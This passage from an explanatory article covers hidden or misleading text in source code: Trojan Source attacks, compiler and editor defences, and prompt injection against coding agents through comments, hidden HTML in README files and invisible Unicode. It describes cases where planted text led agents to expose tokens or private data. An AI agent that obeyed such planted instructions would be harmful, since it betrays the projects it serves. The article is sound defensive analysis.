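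| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 10.3% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 2.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 38.9% |

When Codex and OpenCode both ran GPT-5.4, text planted in a test file succeeded in about half of the runs in Codex and about one in eight in OpenCode. The software around the model evidently matters as well as the model. Judging by the percentages, each figure probably comes from about 40 runs or fewer, so small differences mean little. The results are also grouped by type of file and don't measure the effect of comments in particular.

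Results also vary with the setting, so a vendor's attack success rate for one setting is a poor guide to another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

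Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Training on the instruction hierarchy is meant to produce this resistance, but a 2% success rate is still dangerous if one success exposes every password the shop has.

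### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The expected harm from an attack depends on how likely it is to deceive the agent and what the agent can do once deceived. Better models are less likely to be deceived. Permissions limit what a deceived agent can do, because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. For example, an agent tricked into trying to send the shop's passwords to a stranger will fail if it has no access to them.

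Levi reports in *GitLost* that the security company Noma found that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public project and lead GitHub's agent to reveal data from the organisation's private projects. The attack worked because the agent had access to private projects that the outsider couldn't read. If the agent had been able to read only the public project, the same deception would have exposed nothing private.

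A coding agent deceived by a comment can be what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the paper argues that nobody can fully fix a language model in this way. It recommends that developers reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and consider not using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

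The agency's advice, as summarised in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, includes putting fixed safeguards on a model's actions and giving it no more privileges than the people whose text it handles. Anyone can open an issue in a public project, so by this rule an agent that reads issues should be able to do little more than a member of the public could.

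The table applies the idea to the shop.

| Agent's task | Access it needs | Access to withhold | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort new issues | Read issues and add labels | Secrets, commands and changes to code | Wrong labels |
| Review a change | Read the code and post a review | Secrets and permission to merge the change | A bad review |
| Fix a bug | Edit a separate copy of the code and run its tests | Customer data, live systems and unneeded network access | Bad code awaiting review |

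The first row follows Nakibly and Babo's recommendation closely. They also advise projects to keep secrets away from any automated job that an outsider can start by sending a message.

Permissions protect less against a false claim of safety, since the agent can cause harm through an action it is supposed to take. In the shop, a reviewing agent that believes the assurance about the checkout form can do harm just by approving the change, which takes no password or special command. For this reason, Nakibly and Babo advise against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate. The shop could require a developer's approval as well, or an automated test that checks that the server rejects an excessive discount rate sent to it directly.

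## What was Trojan Source, and how did compilers and editors respond?

Trojan Source is a way of hiding a change to a program from the people who review it. It disguises where a comment begins and ends, so text that looks like code can be part of a comment, or the reverse. Most deceptive comments mislead through their wording instead. Boucher and Anderson made the method public in November 2021 and published the full paper, *Trojan Source*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. According to the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post that announced it, also titled *Trojan Source*, the idea came from their earlier work, which used similar characters to mislead translation and content-filtering systems.

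### Two orders for the same text

English runs from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. When a line mixes the two directions, software sets the display order using the Bidirectional Algorithm from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The algorithm doesn't always produce the order a writer wants, so Unicode also includes bidirectional control characters, which are invisible and change the display order of the text around them without changing the stored order.

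Unicode's bidirectional control characters work on English text too, and a writer can nest them to make the characters in a line appear in almost any order. Compilers process the characters in their stored order and ignore the display rules, so a reviewer can see a different program from the one the compiler processes.

Most programming languages treat a control character in the code itself as an error. The main exceptions are comments and string literals (quoted text that the program uses as data), because a lexer skips whatever a comment contains and a string can hold almost any character. But the display rules don't stop at the end of a comment or string, so a control character inside one can move the neighbouring code on the screen.

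Suppose an outsider submits a change to the online shop's code, and the reviewer sees a line that limits discounts to 50%. In the stored file, that line could be inside a comment, and the program would then have no limit. Boucher and Anderson also describe the opposite case, where an instruction to leave a function early looks like part of a comment but runs. In a third variant, text that looks like a comment after a string is really part of the string, so a comparison with that string fails.

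Trojan Source demonstrates the attack in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. Before the researchers contacted anyone, only the compiler for Solidity, a smart-contract language, had any defence, and it missed some of the control characters.

Many editors show comments in a different colour, but this does not reliably expose the trick. Boucher and Anderson saw odd colouring in some editors, though it varied with the editor and the attack, so an attacker could look for a version that appeared normal in the reviewers' software. The control characters also survive copying and pasting, so a programmer could unknowingly bring them into a project from a web page.

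### Letters that look alike

Boucher and Anderson also reported a related problem that involves no reordering. Some Latin letters look the same as Cyrillic or Greek ones, but a compiler treats them as different characters. Someone could add a second function to the shop's code and name it `allowed_discount`, with one letter replaced by its Cyrillic lookalike. A reviewer couldn't see which function a line was calling.

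This worked in 10 of the 12 languages. GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, rejected the test program, and Rust's compiler accepted it with a warning about confusable letters. Invisible characters in function names worked less often, because nearly all the compilers already rejected them. The researchers argue that these checks set a precedent for adding one against Trojan Source.

### Why the check looks for unterminated characters

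The simplest defence is to ban bidirectional control characters from source files. Programmers who need one in a string can still write an escape sequence, a visible code that the language converts into the character. Escape sequences don't work in comments, because the compiler ignores everything in them.

Under a total ban, people could still write comments in Hebrew or Arabic, but they couldn't use control characters to correct how those comments appear, so an honest comment could mislead readers. Leroy and Davis (2024), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, give the example of an Arabic sentence that means YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. Without its two control characters, it appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

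Schindelin, in *ci*, proposed an automatic check that would disallow directional formatting in the Git project's own files. Bjarmason (2021), who reviewed the proposal, asked how it would affect translations into right-to-left languages.

Boucher and Anderson suggest a narrower rule that bans only unterminated control characters. The characters used in the attack work like brackets, with one opening a stretch of text that has its own direction and another closing it. An opening character is unterminated if the comment or string ends before the matching closing character. Its effect can then continue into the code that follows, up to the end of the line. If the comment contains both characters, the code outside it stays in place.

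A lexer can apply this rule easily because it already finds the start and end of every comment and string. In outline, the check works like this:

1. At the start of a comment or string, begin an empty list.
2. At each opening character, add an entry to the list.
3. At each matching closing character, remove the latest entry.
4. If any entries remain when the comment or string ends, give a warning or an error.

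On their website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson recommend this check for compilers, interpreters and build systems. They also recommend a warning or an error for names that mix confusable letters from different scripts. They say editors and code-hosting sites should make both kinds of character noticeable.

The narrower rule protects the code but not the wording of the comment, because a properly closed pair of bidirectional characters can still reorder the words between them. A reviewer may then read something different from what the file contains. Haskell's compiler warns about closed pairs as well. Haskell's *Bidirectional formatting warning [GHC-03272]* gives the example of a comment in which the words "bidirectional format" appear backwards. Programmers who intended the reordering can turn the warning off.

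### Ninety-nine days to prepare

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and gave recipients 99 days to prepare defences before publication. They contacted 19 companies and organisations. All 19 confirmed receiving the report, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. The researchers noticed that recipients tended to dismiss a report quickly if it didn't resemble a well-known kind of vulnerability. Eleven recipients had programmes that pay for such reports, and five of those paid an average of about $2,250.

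It was also unclear whose problem this was. MITRE, which issues identification numbers for vulnerabilities, issued the two for Trojan Source against the Unicode specification. But the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, said in a note reproduced in Alpine Linux's *CVE-2021-42574* that the issue is "in the nature of international text" and can affect any application that supports Unicode. In the rest of the note, reproduced in Vulners' *UB:CVE-2021-42574*, the Consortium added that it had already documented this class of vulnerability and that its rules let applications adjust how they order program text.

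Compiler developers didn't accept the blame either, but the Rust and GCC projects both decided to protect their users. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) states that the issue is not a flaw in the Rust compiler. Polacek (2021), in *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters [CVE-2021-42574]*, describes it as "not a compiler bug" in the patch that added a defence to GCC.

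### What each project did

The table shows how each project responded to bidirectional control characters.

| Tool | Response | Does it cover properly closed characters? |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Refuses to compile the file | Yes |
| GCC | Warns | Only on a stricter setting |
| LLVM's clang-tidy | Warns, if a developer runs it | No |
| Java compiler | None, because its developers left the matter to editors | No |
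| GitHub | Displays a warning with the file | Yes |
| Bitbucket | Highlights the characters and explains the risk | Yes |
| GitLab | Makes the characters visible | Yes |
| Visual Studio Code | Makes the characters visible | Yes |

Rust's response was the strictest. Its developers released version 1.56.1 on 1 November 2021, the day the finding became public, with one check for comments and another for strings. By default, both reject nine control characters, even if the programmer has closed them. This is the total ban that Boucher and Anderson thought would penalise legitimate users. The current compiler still denies these characters in comments by default, according to *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT*. Rust's *text_direction_codepoint_in_comment.rs* applies a similar check to comments in manifests, the files that describe a package to Rust's package manager.

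GCC has followed the narrower rule since version 12, warning about unterminated bidirectional control characters in comments, strings and names, but a warning doesn't stop the program from compiling. A stricter setting warns about every bidirectional control character. By default, GCC ignores characters written as escape sequences, but *Update -Wbidi-chars documentation* (Polacek, 2022) explains how to include them.

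GCC's warning could also have misled readers, because a compiler usually prints the line it is warning about, and a terminal could display that line in the same deceptive order as an editor. A follow-up patch by David Malcolm prevents this by making GCC print visible codes in place of the control characters.

The LLVM project, which develops the Clang compiler, put its check in a separate linter, clang-tidy. serge-sans-paille (2021) added it in *Misleading bidirectional detection*, and LLVM's *MisleadingBidirectionalCheck* says the current version warns about unterminated bidirectional sequences. Boucher and Anderson report that LLVM left the check out of the compiler over performance concerns. Developers who use Clang but never run clang-tidy therefore don't get the warning. Another clang-tidy check, described in LLVM's *misc-misleading-identifier*, finds names that contain right-to-left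 characters, so it would flag even a harmless Hebrew variable name.

Java's developers said the attack was an issue for code editors, not the language. Russ Cox, then technical lead of the Go language, also thought the compiler was the wrong place for a fix, according to *Detect Trojan Source Attack* (2021). He considered the problem relatively minor and wanted the attention it was getting to go to better review of code and dependencies.

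Opponents of compiler checks say that a compiler's job is to compile, and that checks on suspicious code belong in linters. Boucher and Anderson reply that a check in the compiler protects far more people. They point out that most C compilers already warn about `gets`, an unsafe standard function. A compiler also processes code from outside packages, which the shop's developers may never open in an editor. But a compiler warning may come after a reviewer has approved the change, so reviewers still need to see the right text.

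Code-hosting sites can warn people during review. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on any file that contains such text, and told users they could ignore it if the characters were intentional and not malformed. In 2025, GitHub added a warning about hidden Unicode text more generally, noting that AI in particular may read such text differently from how it appears. Atlassian (2021), which makes Bitbucket, highlights the characters and shows an explanation when the user points at them, although its mobile apps show only the highlighting. Boucher and Anderson report that GitLab marks possible look-alike letters as well as control characters.

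Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, began showing directional control characters by default in *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021). *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) added highlighting for other invisible characters and for letters that could be mistaken for basic English ones. The editor's developers warned that this would not detect every attack, and they left highlighting off by default in Markdown documents. For code from an unknown source, they recommended restricted mode, which highlights every character outside the basic English set.

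*Exposing Trojan Source exploits in Emacs* (Corbet, 2021) describes a disagreement among Emacs developers over how prominently an editor should flag suspicious text. They settled on highlighting only text that a set of rules identifies as a likely attack. Vim needed no change, because it already displayed the control characters as numbers.

### Had anyone used the attack?

Boucher and Anderson wanted to know whether attackers had found the method first. GitHub searched for unterminated control characters in the comments and strings of all public commits it had received between January and mid-October 2021. Of more than a billion commits, 7,444 matched, and these led to 2,096 different files that were still public.

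False positives made up 98.8% of the results. Some were badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and others had a stray control character at the start of a file path. The researchers suspect that programming tools had inserted most of the characters and failed to close them.

The other 1.2% used techniques similar to Trojan Source, but Boucher and Anderson describe no attack on a real project among them. One was a test file for Slither, a tool that scans smart contracts for this kind of trick. Others were JavaScript programs deliberately made hard to read. Two came from recipients of the confidential report who had tried the method in public before the agreed date.

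Rust's developers searched every version of every package published on crates.io, the language's package site. Five packages contained any of the nine control characters, and none used them maliciously. The strict ban therefore affected very few existing Rust packages, though the search can't show how many people would have wanted to use the characters in future.

Fewer than one commit in 130,000 matched the GitHub search, so most projects would rarely have to investigate a false alarm. Boucher and Anderson expect false alarms to decline as toolmakers learn to close the characters properly. Both searches ended before the disclosure, so they can't show whether anyone has used the method since.

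### Unicode's guidance on source code

The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021. Honermann (2022) invited comments on the group's first draft in *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*. The last public review, recorded in the Consortium's *Draft UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling*, closed in July 2023. Leroy and Davis edited the version published in January 2024.

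Unicode's guidance on source code advises against prohibiting directional control characters and recommends changing how editors display code. An editor should divide each line into pieces, such as names, operators and the contents of comments, and arrange them in a single direction used for the whole file. It should apply the bidirectional rules separately inside each piece. A control character in a comment could then rearrange the comment but couldn't move any code. Visual Studio Code has largely worked this way since version 1.66.

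This approach also covers cases that a check for unterminated characters would miss. In one of Leroy and Davis's examples, a loop appears to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last. The letters are stored in the opposite order, so the loop never runs. The line contains no control characters, because the Hebrew letters alone cause the reordering. Another example uses right-to-left marks, which are invisible characters that don't open a stretch of text and so don't need closing. They aren't among the nine characters that Rust rejected in 2021.

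For look-alike letters, Leroy and Davis recommend comparing whole names. In 2021, Visual Studio Code began highlighting individual letters that resemble English ones. Leroy and Davis consider this a mistake because people who write in other scripts would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off. Those people are also the most likely to type a letter from the wrong alphabet by accident.

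A simple ban on mixed scripts would cause similar trouble, because a Russian programmer might reasonably combine "HTTP" with the Russian word for "request" in one name. Leroy and Davis would split such a name where its capital letters or punctuation show a boundary, and warn only if one part contains a mixture that a reader could mistake for a single script. But this check can't catch a name written entirely in Cyrillic letters that looks English. A tool can find those names by converting every name to a "skeleton", in which look-alike letters have the same form, and warning when two different names have the same skeleton. Rust's compiler already compares all the names within a package for this purpose.

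Leroy and Davis also describe a way to disguise where a comment ends without reordering text or using look-alike letters. Unicode has several characters that can end a line, and not every compiler recognises all of them. If an editor starts a new line where the compiler doesn't, a safety check that appears below a comment may be part of the comment. Their solution is for languages and editors to recognise the same set of line endings.

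Software that displays code in a terminal or an emailed patch usually doesn't distinguish comments from the rest of the code, so better editors can't help people who read it there. For these cases, Leroy and Davis specify a tool that rewrites the file without changing what the program does. It closes any open control characters in block comments and adds direction marks where the code would otherwise appear in the wrong order. The language has to allow these marks between tokens, which is one reason Leroy and Davis oppose banning directional characters altogether.

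## Which Trojan Source defences work for agents that read comments?

Trojan Source defences address the difference between what a compiler processes and what a human reviewer sees. A coding agent's model receives the stored characters, as a compiler does, but it also reads the comments, as a person does.

| Reader | Order of the characters | Comments | Invisible characters in a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
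| Compiler | As stored | Discards them | Skips them, unless it has a check for them |
| Person | As displayed | Reads them | Doesn't see them, unless the editor marks them |
| Model | As stored | Reads them | Receives them, unless other software removes them first |

The original attack should be less likely to mislead a model than a person. When an outsider disguises a comment as code that caps a discount, the model receives the characters in the same order as the compiler, with the comment marker before the supposed cap. No one seems to have published a test of how reliably models read such a file, and the control characters might still confuse them.

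But agents have also created a problem that hardly existed in 2021. An agent may read and act on an invisible message in a comment. Such a message used to go unread, because reviewers couldn't see it and the compiler skipped the comment.

### Text that only the model receives

Some Unicode characters take up no space on the screen. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models' tokenizers keep certain invisible characters as separate tokens, so a model can receive a message that its user can't see. *Amp Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says its author told all the major model vendors that their models were interpreting such characters as instructions.

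Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and kept 130 that had no visible effect. According to the paper, some of these might still show up in other browsers or editors. A scanner should therefore identify characters by their Unicode numbers, not by how a file looks on one developer's screen.

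Text made of ordinary letters can also be hidden. GitHub's issues, pull requests and README files use Markdown, a simple formatting language that allows HTML. The web page doesn't show HTML comments, but a model that reads the raw Markdown receives them (Microsoft, 2026). In one attack that Nakibly and Babo found, the maintainers of Google's Gemini CLI saw an ordinary bug report about special characters in a key. The raw text also contained a comment with instructions for the project's agent to expose an access token.

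HTML comments are a far more common way to reach agents than invisible characters. Nakibly and Babo searched the README files of the two million most popular projects on GitHub and found hidden text aimed at agents in 107 of them. The text was in an HTML comment in 105 projects, hidden with page styling in one, and written in invisible characters in one. A scan for invisible characters, the closest equivalent of a Trojan Source check, would have found one of the 107 projects.

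This ratio may not hold for source files, which the researchers didn't search. Editors display the comments in source files, so hiding text there requires invisible characters or a display trick. Character scans should therefore matter more for source code than for README files, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

### Scanning files before the agent reads them

The harness could scan each file for suspicious characters when the agent asks for it. If it finds any, it could warn the developer, refuse to open the file, or remove them from the model's copy. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes keeping the raw text, making a cleaned copy, and raising an alert if the two differ. The software would log every character it dropped or replaced, and would need approval to continue if risky characters appeared near code.

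Alerts about invisible characters would be rare, but most would be false alarms. Nakibly and Babo found invisible characters in 1,777 of the two million README files, or 0.09%. Nearly all were legitimate. Some emoji and flags need them, and Persian spelling uses one to stop neighbouring letters from joining. The researchers counted only one message to agents, which asked them to praise one contributor's commits. HTML comments appeared in 88,983 README files, so flagging every file with one would produce about fifty times as many alerts.

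Removing the characters automatically can also change legitimate text, though it sounds simpler. The best evidence on this side effect comes from a related task, detecting prose written by language models. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), removing inserted invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly. The rest differed only because the cleaning also changed characters in the original text.

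Look-alike letters were harder to clean. Unicode's full list of look-alikes dealt with 98.0% of the substituted letters, compared with 61.8% for a shorter, hand-picked list. But cleaning with the full list made four of the nine detectors more likely to mistake human writing for a model's, while the shorter list did this to none of them.

Cleaning could cause worse problems in source code:

- If the shop's code has a second `allowed_discount` spelled with one Cyrillic letter, converting that letter gives the model two functions with the same name. The compiler still treats them as different functions, so the model now has the less accurate view.
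- If the agent saves a cleaned version of the shop's Persian translations, customers will see misspelled words.
- An editing tool that replaces an exact string, like Claude Code's, may not find the cleaned string in the real file.

A warning before the agent opens the file avoids all of these, although someone then has to look at the file.

### What coding tools and code-hosting sites do

Several products already handle hidden text, but their documentation mostly describes text other than source code.

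| Product | What it does | Text it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's website | Warns people about hidden Unicode characters | Files that someone views on the site |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Removes hidden characters and HTML comments | Issues and the discussion below them |
| Claude Code | Removes most HTML comments | Instruction files, when it loads them as instructions |
| Visual Studio Code | Highlights invisible characters | Files that someone opens in the editor |

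GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents says the cloud agent filters out hidden characters that someone could use to put harmful instructions in issues or the discussion below them. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists HTML comments among the hidden characters that the filter removes from user input.

In a November 2025 post, GitHub said it wants its agents to receive only information that maintainers can clearly see. It displays the files that an agent uses as context and tries to remove invisible or masked text. In its example, a maintainer assigns an issue to the agent without knowing that the issue contains invisible instructions.

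Neither the card nor the training page mentions filtering the source files that an agent opens, and the card lists the filter only for the cloud agent. For Copilot CLI, which works on a developer's own computer, the card describes permission prompts before the tool changes files or runs potentially dangerous commands. The developer can then judge the action, but may not know about the hidden text that led to it.

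GitHub's website warns people when a source file contains bidirectional Unicode characters. It advises them to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that they are necessary. The warning doesn't change the file, so an agent that reads a downloaded copy still gets the characters.

Model vendors could protect every tool built on their models by removing the characters. In 2025, Embrace The Red reported that OpenAI seemed to be the only vendor doing this in the model or its API. Sourcegraph fixed the problem in its coding agent, Amp. Other vendors may have done the same since.

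GitHub's card gives no figures for how well its filter works. In the closest measurement, Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from issues and pull requests, and none of the attacks worked without the HTML comments. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on hidden text in source files.

### Raw files and rendered pages

Removing HTML comments gives the model the same text that a person sees on the web page, but it can also remove rules that an agent needs. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow the contribution rules of 12 open-source projects, using 823 automatic checks called SWE-CC. Some of the rules came from templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request for the contributor to fill in.

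The researchers' software fetched these templates as raw text, because rendered pages drop HTML comments and templates carry much of their guidance in them. A rule that someone reads from a rendered template, they note, "can come out inverted". For example, the shop's template might contain these two lines:

```markdown
<!-- Leave the next step to the finance team. -->
- [ ] Update the published price list
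```

The rendered page shows only the second line. An agent that read the page would update the price list, contrary to the template's instructions for contributors. It's unclear how often real templates cause this kind of mistake.

An agent doesn't have to obey the raw text it reads. Dang and colleagues told the model that collected the rules to treat anything on a page as material to extract, never as an instruction to follow.

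An agent preparing a contribution needs the comments in the project's template, but an agent sorting strangers' issues usually has no use for comments that strangers have hidden. Nakibly and Babo advise removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it, which would keep the template's comments and remove the strangers'. But when an outsider opens a pull request, the template's comments arrive under the outsider's name, so a filter that relies on that name would remove them too. Of 13,141 items that the researchers' classifiers had marked as containing hidden text for agents, 7,890 (60%) had no hidden text other than template text.

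They found this by comparing the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025. A filter could make the same comparison before removing anything. Nakibly and Babo recommend that projects track the template comments and hidden markers they rely on, and review any hidden text that matches neither.

A filter also has to parse Markdown. GitHub displays an HTML comment if it is inside a code block, so a filter that only searches for comment markers could delete part of a visible code sample from a bug report.

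### Showing the approver what the model received

A tool can show the user more of what the model reads instead of removing text from the model's input. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines the protocol that many coding agents use to connect to outside tools. The protocol does not require the tool description that a user approves to match the text the model receives. Rashidi proposes approval screens that faithfully reproduce the text the model receives.

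The same idea would suit code review. Before approving an agent's change, the shop's developer could see the comments the agent read, with a visible code in place of each invisible character. GCC already prints such codes in its warnings. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends showing these codes in programs and database queries that a model writes, and asking the user for explicit confirmation.

An accurate view has to come from the harness's records, because the model may not have received the whole file. Dang and colleagues gave agents the URLs of projects' rules and asked them to look there first. The agents tried to fetch a rule document in 28.9% of runs but received text from one in only 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness limited how much output it returned, and others because of errors decoding non-ASCII characters.

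Agents read far more text than a reviewer can check, so a useful screen would probably highlight only the places where the text the model receives differs from what the reviewer would normally see. None of the studies described here tested whether such a screen helps reviewers catch more attacks.

### Separating comments from code

A compiler's lexer throws comments away, but other software can use a lexer to find and keep them. Python's standard library includes a lexer, `tokenize`, that returns each comment as a token with its position in the file. A harness could use it to handle comments separately before the model reads the code.

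This version of the shop's file shows why a search for hash signs isn't enough:

```python
import legacy_prices  # noqa: F401
BADGE_COLOUR = "#ff0000"

def allowed_discount(rate):
    """Return the discount to apply, never more than 50%."""
    # the checkout form has already validated the rate
    return min(rate, 0.60)
```

| Text | What the lexer reports | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| `# noqa: F401` | A comment | It tells a linter to ignore an unused import |
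| `"#ff0000"` | A string | A search for hash signs would cut the line in half |
| The line in triple quotes | A string | Only a parser can tell that it is a docstring |
| `# the checkout form has…` | A comment | None |

An agent that never saw a directive comment on an import might delete the import as unused, or rewrite the line and lose the directive. Software that hides comments from agents therefore needs a list of the directive comments that the project's tools obey.

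Docstrings need similar care because some programs print them as help text, and Python's `doctest` module runs the examples in them. Deleting a docstring from the file can therefore change what the program or its tests do. Removing it only from the model's copy doesn't affect the program, but the copy then lacks text that may appear in the output.

Strings can also contain comments in another language. If the shop's Python code includes a database query with its own comments, Python's lexer returns the whole query as one string. To find those comments, the software has to recognise the string as a query and then run a second lexer on it.

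Once the harness has separated the comments, it can do one of three things with them.

**Labelling comments** means giving the model each comment with a note that it is a comment and that nobody has verified it. This keeps all the information, but there seems to be no published test of such labels with coding agents. In the output-prediction experiments, telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore comments barely improved its direct answers, so a label alone may not help much.

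**Withholding comments** from the model, or comment stripping, gave mixed results in Thornton's tests. If the software replaces each comment with blank space instead of closing the gap, line numbers in error messages still match the model's copy of the code.

As in Thornton's two-pass defence, the model does the task once with the comments and once without, but the agent then investigates why the results differ. If a reviewing model reports a missing check on the discount rate only when the comments are removed, a comment may have led it to omit the warning.

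Chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 70% of its reviews, whether or not it sees the comments. Two independent reviews will then disagree about the flaw with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

An agent would have to read the code several times both with and without a comment before attributing a difference in its conclusions to that comment. Even a consistent difference shows only that the comment influenced the model, not that the comment is false. A true comment explaining why an apparent flaw is harmless would have the same effect.

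### False claims in ordinary letters

The comment about the checkout form in the example passes every character check. It has no control characters or look-alike letters, and the developer sees the same words that the model receives. A lexer correctly identifies it as a comment but can't determine whether the form validates the rate.

Compilers could adopt automatic defences against Trojan Source because programming languages define exactly where a comment ends, but they don't define how to check whether a comment is true.

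Someone who expects a tool to remove comments can also make the same claim elsewhere:

| Place | Example | Would removing comments remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | `# the checkout form has already validated the rate` | Yes |
| Docstring | `"""Apply a rate that the checkout form has validated."""` | Only if the tool removes docstrings too |
| Function name | `apply_validated_rate` | No |
| Log message | `log("rate validated at checkout")` | No |
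| Commit message | "Rate is already validated at checkout" | No, because it isn't in the file |

In the CodeCrash experiments, false print messages lowered the accuracy of models' direct answers about as much as generic false comments did. A tool can't remove function names and log messages the way it removes comments, because they are part of the program.
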